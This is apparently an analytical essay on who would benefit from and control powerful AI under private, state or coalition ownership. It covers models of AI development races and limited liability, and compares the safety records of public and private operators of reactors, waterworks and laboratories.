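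Exchanging the profit cap for a 26% stake made the foundation richer if OpenAI does fairly well and poorer if it does spectacularly well. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times, and so could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company paid out $800 billion, the foundation would get nothing under the cap but $208 billion from the stake. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. It would get the same amount either way at a payout of about $1.35 trillion. Under the cap, outsiders were therefore due the most if a lasting lead made OpenAI immensely rich. These figures ignore any dilution of the foundation's stake, as well as its right to extra shares, which would narrow the gap at high payouts.

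At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that this made the foundation the largest charity in the United States. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had received its shares only two months before the year ended. It has also pledged $25 billion in the longer run, though nobody outside the foundation has a right to any particular sum.

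Anthropic never had a cap, but its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that total about 1.67 billion shares after the company's listing, so the pledge was worth roughly $130 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders made the pledge as individuals, however, and they will choose who benefits.

### Public ownership

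In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI. Another proposal that year was for the state to hold 5% of AI companies.

A 5% holding in an AI company would bring Americans much less than ordinary corporation tax, provided that the company actually paid the tax. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in late 2026, a 5% holding would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. If a company earned $5 trillion a year, American corporation tax at 21% would raise $1.05 trillion a year, or about $3,100 per American. Even if the company paid out everything left after tax, the 5% holding would add only about $580 per American, about a fifth as much as the tax.

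In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) give a reason to want shares as well as taxes. They compare proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the machines and companies that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens control companies only through the laws their representatives pass. A public wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives people their own shares, so they don't depend on the state to collect and pass on the money.

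Control may matter because workers have historically been able to strike, and they would lose that power if machines did all the work. A government or a few owners might then decide to stop paying them. Trammell and Ho reply that this may be too pessimistic, since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. They also consider whether the rich might keep giving voluntarily, but know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

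None of these schemes automatically helps foreigners. Alaska's oil fund pays dividends to Alaskans, and Norway's pays for Norwegian public services.

### What a state would send abroad

Aid budgets are a fair guide to how much a state would share with foreigners. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. The United States gave about 0.24%, and in 2025 it closed its main aid agency. If a state-owned AI project added $5 trillion to American income and the government gave the same 0.24% of it to foreigners, they would receive $12 billion, or about $1.50 each.

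A state that worries about relative gain would also avoid giving foreigners anything that strengthened a rival. American rules on chip exports show how such a state decides which countries can buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let about 18 close allies buy chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, including India and Poland, and barred sales to China and Russia. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

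Trump also loosened the ban on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but not for the best chips. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a chip as it sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they entered the country for testing.

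The American government sold China chips but withheld the best ones, to keep China a step behind. It accepted some loss of its lead in return for money and influence. Supporters of the policy argued that Chinese developers would otherwise switch to Chinese chips. Buyers paid full price, so even the most generous American policy was a form of trade.

States share a little of their gains from AI with outsiders. In 2024 the American government and several companies pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, according to Dennis and colleagues. China's open-weight models are worth far more than that to poorer countries, although sharing them also suits China because it is behind in AI.

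### Would a national project be more equal?

Bostrom argues that a public project would probably not spread its gains more widely across the world as a whole than a private one would. He measures the spread with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Suppose every American owns an equal part of a national AI project and nobody else owns any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. Line everyone up from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot the share of the project that the people so far own between them. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises straight to 100%. The area under it is a thin triangle:

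*area = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021*

*Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96*

For a company that anyone can invest in, Bostrom starts from an estimated Gini coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth, so he guesses a higher figure for share ownership, 0.90 to 0.92. That is still more equal than 0.96.

The ranking depends on the measure of inequality, though. In the national project, the top 1% of the world's people would own 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24%. The richest 1% own almost half of global wealth and probably at least as much of the world's shares, so the national project is more equal by this measure. Under either arrangement, the typical person in the world would own almost nothing.

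Taxes alone would not overturn the result. If the United States took 21% of the company's profit and divided it equally among Americans, the index would rise to at most about 0.93. Bostrom expects taxes to help his case, because other governments would tax their own residents' dividends and spend the money on public services. But most of that money would go to countries that already have many shareholders.

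Prices could matter more than ownership. If competition leaves companies with a few per cent of the value, as Nordhaus found, an index of share ownership is a poor measure of who benefits. Bostrom similarly notes that several competing companies would lose much of their profit to customers. A national project could also sell its services cheaply abroad, or refuse to sell them at all.

The comparison changes most when it measures control instead of economic stakes. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes whatever their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. If the remaining votes were spread like the world's shares, the index for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the national project. Even that understates the concentration of control, because a majority can outvote everyone else. Bostrom,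 though, doubts that ordinary Americans would in practice have equal control over a national project. His calculation is a good reason not to call a national project fair to the world, but it gives little support to the idea that today's companies would be much fairer.

### What a coalition would offer non-members

A coalition may need other countries to follow safety rules, which gives it a motive to share that a single firm lacks. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

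MacAskill's proposal makes the most specific offer, which is 10% of the shares for countries that obey the rules. If the project paid out $5 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, they would receive $500 billion. Half of that, divided by population, would come to about $30 per person. The other half, divided equally among the countries, would give each one $1.3 billion, which is trivial for India but about $60 per person in Malawi. Malawians would get about $90 each in total, more than a tenth of their present average income.

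A country with its own AI project would compare the offer with what it could win by racing:

*it stops if: shared benefit × chance that the coalition pays > chance of winning × prize − cost of racing*

Suppose the country has a 5% chance of winning $2 trillion and would spend $60 billion trying. Racing then has an expected value of $40 billion. An offer of $70 billion to stop is not enough if the country sees only a 50% chance of being paid, because it expects $35 billion. At 80% it expects $56 billion and should stop.

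The form of the benefit matters too. If the coalition shares chips or training methods that raise the country's chance of winning to 10%, racing becomes worth $140 billion and the country rejects the offer. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more intense for this reason. Money or restricted access is safer for the coalition, because a country can use shared technology in ways the supplier didn't intend. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

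An exchange should last longer than a gift, since a coalition that stops sharing loses what it gets in return. But an exchange also lets the coalition coerce poor countries, which might have to accept rules they had no part in writing. A country with no AI project has little to offer, so a coalition that shared only in exchange for restraint would give most to potential rivals and least to the poorest countries. Once the coalition had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make it keep its promise to share, or any of its other promises.

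### Who receives, how much, and who can insist

The table applies one proposal or policy for each owner to a project that earns $5 trillion a year.

| Owner | Who receives | How much | Can they enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that has signed the Windfall Clause | Potentially anyone in the world | $488 billion, about $60 per person | Only if the contract gives someone the right to sue |
| American state taxing a firm | Americans | $1.05 trillion, about $3,100 per American | Yes, through elections and courts |
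| American state sending aid abroad, from its own project | Foreigners | $12 billion, about $1.50 each | No |
| Coalition on MacAskill's terms | Countries that obey the rules | $500 billion, about $30 per person plus $1.3 billion per country | Partly, if they already hold the shares |

Of the three owners, a state makes the largest and most enforceable promise to its own citizens but the smallest to foreigners. A coalition is more likely than a state to set aside a fixed share for foreigners, because it can get restraint in return, but no coalition has yet adopted such terms. A firm could reach the most people, through low prices if it has strong rivals and through donations if it doesn't, but donations are the least reliable of these methods. OpenAI wrote a cap on investors' returns into its legal structure, but the cap lasted only six years because those who stood to gain from removing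 it could negotiate the change. Only the nonprofit's board and the state attorneys general who reviewed the deal represented the intended beneficiaries, all of humanity.

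## How rivalry and liability make reckless deployment likelier

An owner may deploy a system that it knows to be dangerous because a rival might overtake it if it waits, or because other people might bear most of the harm if something goes wrong.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

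A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as:

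*(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it chooses complete safety.

The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

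| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, at *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

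The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead, because skimping on safety then gains them little on average. Learning about rivals can raise or lower the danger, because a leader takes more risk when it sees a rival close behind and less when it sees a wide gap.

Racing leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates that, for two teams with enmity of 1, each team's average payoff is half the average level of safety. Two completely safe teams would each expect a payoff of 0.5. If racing cuts average safety to a third, each expects only 0.17, and neither has improved its odds of winning.

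These results depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that could escape most of the harm would take more risk than the model predicts.

### What later models change

The better research team sometimes loses, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a state's odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness approaches zero, the result becomes a coin toss and neither state cuts corners.

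The finding about information depends on decisiveness. In the plotted case, where enmity is 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own if decisiveness is below about 6, and more risk if it is above that. The warning about public information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would almost settle. Outsiders can compare the leading AI models, which are often nearly tied, but small leads have so far settled very little.

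Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. This fits AI better, because several developers run powerful systems in-house and any of them could cause a disaster. Each state is then less protected by its own caution, so it takes less care. If both states' precautions count equally and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner's precautions count.

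Their historical evidence is thin, with only one example for each of the four situations they compare. They argue, for example, that the United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But this doesn't show that the United States built its missiles carelessly.

A state that is behind may be the most dangerous one. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states learn more about a technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it. A laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or too far behind to have much chance. But a bitter enemy that is not far behind deploys a risky version, because it can't win otherwise. In that case, the danger to both states falls if the laggard catches up.

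Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire by tempting states to deploy more powerful versions they would otherwise have left alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker effect among companies. In his example, a rule makes three racing labs raise the share of their computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by also putting more into making their systems more capable, so the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 54%, less than it would if they didn't speed up.

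### Racing at a loss

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that they might go further. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing for AGI even though its expected value to the winner is negative.

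Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. The firm that builds it first gains 20 if there is no disaster, and everyone loses 100 if there is. Winning has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. But a firm that drops out can expect −30, because a rival's AGI carries the same risk, so it keeps racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

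She and her co-authors think a firm could sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing itself to caution. Gan is less hopeful. In his model, three equal labs are each worth something whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize. If one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and they speed up if the prize is smaller.

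### When waiting pays

Suppose a leader's new system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the leader deploys it now. Waiting to do more tests would cut this to 10%. But with probability *q* the leader loses its lead while it waits, and the rival deploys its own system with a 20% chance of disaster. Let *D* be the leader's loss from a disaster and *W* its gain from beating the rival.

If the leader deploys now, its expected loss from disaster is 0.20*D*. If it waits and keeps the lead, this falls to 0.10*D*. If it waits and loses the lead, it still faces 0.20*D* and also loses *W*. Waiting therefore pays when:

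*0.10 × (1 − q) × D > q × W*

At *q* = 0.2 this becomes 0.08*D* > 0.2*W*, so *D* must exceed 2.5 times *W*.

The formula leaves out the prize the leader would lose in a disaster. If the leader gets *W* only when nothing goes wrong, waiting becomes more attractive, and at *q* = 0.2, *D* only has to exceed *W* for waiting to be the better choice.

| Chance of losing the lead (*q*) | Waiting pays if *D* exceeds | If a disaster also costs the leader the prize |
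|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 × *W* | Waiting always pays |
| 20% | 2.5 × *W* | 1 × *W* |
| 50% | 10 × *W* | 7 × *W* |
| 80% | 40 × *W* | 31 × *W* |

If the leader is certain to lose its lead by waiting, the world faces a 20% risk whatever the leader does. *D* then drops out of the decision, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't deter the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the AGI race. Because the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect either side's choice.

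Danger can deter firms if they can stop together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. When the danger is low, they race. When it is intermediate, either racing or slowing down can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

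For today's AI companies, *q* is high, because their leads are so short that a rival would probably overtake any company that spent another three months on testing. But *W* is modest, because a company that fell behind could regain the lead with its next model. The temptation would be much stronger if a company thought its next system would speed up its research so much that nobody could catch up.

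### What a firm can lose

Limited liability caps a firm's *D*, because shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the firm's remaining debts. Suppose the firm is worth $2 trillion, beating its rival is worth $500 billion, and *q* is 50%. Waiting would be better for the firm only if *D* exceeded $5 trillion, or $3.5 trillion if a disaster also cost the firm its prize. A disaster that did $20 trillion of harm would exceed both thresholds, but the firm deploys because it can lose only $2 trillion.

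The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Once the possible damages exceed everything the firm owns, it also has no financial reason to care how far they exceed it.

Victims may go uncompensated even when the firm could afford to pay. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down hospitals, the victims have to show that the developer was at fault, and they may not know which model the criminal used. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

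The law could make firms pay before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, has proposed extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because the firm would still have money to pay them. This would work only if dangerous systems tended to cause small accidents first.

Gan's model suggests that better liability rules would not be enough while rivalry continues. He separates two reasons for three labs to race: they compete for a prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its work creates for all three.

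| What influences the labs | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| They compete for the prize and count a third of the danger they add | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count all of that danger | 33% |
| They don't compete for the prize but count only a third of that danger | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 6% |

Having the labs count all the danger is like making them perfectly liable to one another, although the calculation leaves out harm to the public. It more than halves the risk, but ending the contest reduces the risk more. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs in his model would race as fast as those in the scenario.

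### What a state or coalition can lose

A state bears more of *D* than a firm does, because its own citizens would be among the victims and it can't escape the damage by going bankrupt.

Courts do little to restrain states from reckless deployment, since states largely decide when people may sue them. In 1947 fertiliser made under an American government programme exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government was not liable, though Congress later voted to compensate the victims. Foreigners usually have even less recourse. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under a space treaty and received C$3 million.

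A state may also set *W* very high. If it considers defeat by a rival as bad as a disaster, *W* equals *D*, and waiting is the better choice under the formula only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 9%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

The Manhattan Project is a common example of this reasoning. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some stayed uneasy until the first test. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one. But that fear can't explain the test, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan,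 but a project built up during a race can evidently continue after the rival is gone.

If a coalition includes the main rivals, outsiders are unlikely to overtake it, and members that don't lead still share the gains. If *D* is 100, *q* is 5% and *W* is 20, waiting brings such a coalition a benefit of 9.5 and a loss of only 1.

A coalition that shuts its rivals out may frighten them into racing harder, which raises *q*, and its members may come to see defeat as intolerable, which raises *W*. With *q* at 40% and *W* at 60, waiting brings an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 24. If the coalition controls the supply of advanced chips well enough to keep *q* at 5%, the expected gain is 9.5 and the expected loss is 3, with *W* still at 60. An exclusive coalition can therefore be cautious if its rivals can't catch up, but it is likely to be reckless if they can.

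### One Western project or several?

If having more competing labs adds to the danger, merging them is one remedy. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and in Gan's model, going from three labs to two cuts the risk of disaster from 75% to 53%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation helps under some conditions. But we can't tell from a model of identical labs how China would react if Western projects merged and its own did not.

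Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether merging the West's AGI projects would reduce racing. A merged project would have no Western competitors, although teams inside it might still race one another. It could pool the West's chips and build a longer lead over China, which would give it time to pause before the most dangerous steps.

China might respond to a merged American project by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If the government had set it up to beat China, pausing could be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the rush to AGI, but doing so would mean giving up the job the government had hired them to do.

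In the waiting example, the risk of losing the lead to China can decide whether a company deploys. Suppose an American company's *D* is 150, and it would lose 10 if another American company overtook it and 60 if China did. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that another American company overtakes it and a 10% chance that China does. Waiting has an expected benefit of 0.10 × 0.5 × 150 = 7.5 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 10, so the company deploys.

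A merger removes the rivals at home. If China's chance of taking the lead rises only to 15%, the expected gain from waiting is 12.75 and the expected loss is 9, so the merged project waits. If it rises to 25%, the gain is 11.25 and the loss is 15, so the project deploys. The break-even point is 20%. Nobody knows the real chances, so this example can't settle the dispute, but it shows that a merger can end all racing at home without making the West more careful.

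Merging would also end competition on safety. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also gain from selling safer products, if customers can tell which are safer. Forethought is unsure whether these benefits of competition outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

Some alternatives would leave the companies separate. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful, even though it would add a competitor. In Gan's model, labs also slow down if they all publish their discoveries at once, because none of them can get ahead. But foreign rivals could read those discoveries too.

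Forethought tentatively opposes merging AI projects, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. It also expects that merging would improve safety little, partly because it thinks governments could regulate a race among Western companies. It wrote this in December 2024, and American regulation has advanced little since. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord commits them only to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

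The case for merging is therefore stronger for someone who doubts that effective regulation will come, or who thinks AI is likely to escape human control, a risk that the Forethought researchers put below 10%. But that person would still have to explain why China wouldn't speed up.

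## Safety records of state, military and private operators of hazardous technology

In theory, firms and states have different reasons to cut corners on safety. Both have run reactors, waterworks, laboratories and aircraft for decades, so we can compare their records to see whether one kind of owner has been safer. Coalitions have run too few hazardous plants to include in the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

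Suppose a company reports 12 reactor accidents and a navy reports four. The navy looks safer, but the company's reactors ran for 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the navy's for only 100. That makes three accidents per 100 reactor-years for the company and four for the navy. If the company reported every accident and the navy only half, the navy's true rate is eight:

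*true accident rate = reported accidents ÷ (share reported × exposure)*

The number of safety events that operators report can change even when safety doesn't. French nuclear plants declared more events when the local commissions monitoring them had bigger budgets, but there was no significant change in how much care the plants took.

The operators should also use the same technology and answer to the same regulator, because a strict inspector finds more violations than a lenient one.

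Published accident rates don't show whether air forces or airlines are more careful, even though both record their flying hours. Their missions differ, since even military transport crews practise landing on short dirt strips and refuelling in mid-air, which airline crews never do. Military and civil authorities also define accidents differently. If a bird wrecks one very expensive engine, the American military can count it as a "Class A" mishap, its most serious category. Civil investigators generally wouldn't call it an accident if the damage stopped at that engine and nobody was hurt.

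### Reactors that changed hands

About half of America's commercial reactors got new owners after many states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) estimates the effect of these sales by subtracting the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones. For example, if yearly malfunctions fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of two.

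She found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Earlier research had found that output rose by ten percentage points, so the plants didn't become safer by running less.

The sellers in these deals were investor-owned utilities whose prices the government regulated, not the state (Karney 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). The study therefore compares two kinds of profit-seeking firm. The sales changed how much an owner lost when a reactor stopped. A regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers. An independent producer that earned $20 on each megawatt-hour from a one-gigawatt reactor would lose $480,000 each day it was shut down, so it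 had good reason to maintain the plant well.

Hausman stresses that this works only if a strong regulator will shut down unsafe plants. Even then, limited liability remains a problem, and an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. An AI company close to bankruptcy would have a similar incentive.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the finding. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales did no detectable harm, which is some evidence against the fear that profit-seeking buyers would neglect safety. But unsafe events are rare, so a modest effect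 in either direction would be hard to detect. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, and Hausman only presumes that it rises and falls with less serious events.

She also warned in her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, that how cost-cutting affects outsiders depends heavily on the industry. Better management doesn't require a private owner. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study which found that forced outages fell by 25% when Indian states handed their coal plants to autonomous state-owned companies.

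### When governments regulate governments

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) directly compares public and private owners under American environmental law. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison adjusts for factors such as size, past violations and local poverty.

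| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities' failures to test, report or warn | 29% more |
| Financial penalty after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

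The gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is about one percentage point.

Konisky and Teodoro offer a plausible explanation. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A regulator that fines a public hospital takes money from the public it is meant to protect, and it can't credibly threaten to close the only waterworks in town. Public agencies also have allies in politics. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

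When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private owners was no longer significant. Their drinking-water result may also depend on the size of the systems. *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas*, a study of 662 systems in Virginia, found that private systems were 90% more likely than public ones to break monitoring and reporting rules, but found no significant difference in health violations. Many of Virginia's private systems are tiny, whereas Konisky and Teodoro left out systems that served fewer than 10,000 people.

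Nearly all the public bodies in their study were also local. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local governments and only 15 to the federal government. A town council that can't afford a new filter is very different from a defence ministry with a huge budget. The argument about enforcement applies better to a defence ministry, since a regulator would find it at least as hard to punish as a town.

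### Navy reactors and the weapons plants

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955. It says it has operated them for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radiation that harmed anyone. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

Other parts of the same government did much worse. In 1961 an experimental Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Its design meant that pulling a single control rod too far by hand could set off a runaway reaction.

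The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for bombs from 1944. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, reportedly to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That was several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as escaped from the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. People living downwind did not learn of the Hanford release until 1986.

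The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs. A fire in 1957 released plutonium, and the public learned of the contamination only after a second fire in 1969, when independent scientists found plutonium in soil outside the plant. In 1989 the FBI raided the site over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran it, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million.

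Some of the gap comes from the work itself, because handling plutonium is a different job from running a reactor. But the organisations also differed. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the Navy's programme for over 30 years and controlled reactor design, crew training and the selection of officers, whom he interviewed himself. His successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to live with the results of their decisions. A ship that fails its reactor examination can't sail until its crew has fixed the problems. The crew also sleep within metres of the reactor, and an accident could lead foreign ports to turn the Navy's ships away.

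At the weapons plants, managers had to meet production targets, secrecy kept neighbours from complaining, and the government normally covered its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. Congress did not let the Department of Energy fine these contractors until 1988, when most of the damage was already done. The department's *Consent Orders and Settlement Agreements* lists later cases, including one from 1998 over three radiological events at Rocky Flats.

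The Navy does not take the same care in all its operations as it does with reactors. In 2017 two conventionally powered destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. Government auditors found that 37% of the training certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. The fleet had kept sending the ships out anyway because commanders wanted them at sea.

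The Soviet navy also used reactors to power its vessels and had a far worse safety record than the American navy. Eight men died within weeks of a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten died in 1985 when a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok.

### Two anthrax accidents

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, later wrote, based on what others had told him, that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started up without replacing it.

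The programme violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had ratified four years earlier, so the government could not admit to the leak and blamed contaminated meat instead. Doctors had to treat patients without knowing how they had become infected, and Moscow did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from the US Army was alive. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been irradiating spores to kill them and then checking for survivors, but the checks missed some. Live spores had reached nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade, though nobody fell ill. The Pentagon announced the mistake within days, traced the past shipments and stopped new ones.

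Openness explains only part of the difference. Dugway sent small samples to trained scientists, while the Soviet laboratory was processing spores in bulk, in a form meant to spread through the air. But the Maryland laboratory discovered the Army's mistake only because the Army shared its samples with outsiders. If Dugway had kept them all, it might have gone on trusting its faulty tests.

Civilian scientists made a similar mistake in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps regulate work with anthrax in the United States. The agency may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live spores that they thought were dead.

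### Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 3,700 people by the state government's count. Other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. The plant was losing money, and its managers had turned off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical stable. The tower for burning off escaping gas was also out of service. These systems were there to limit a leak whatever its cause, including sabotage, which Union Carbide blames for the disaster. The company settled for $470 million in 1989, an average of about $820 for each of the roughly 570,000 people who eventually received compensation.

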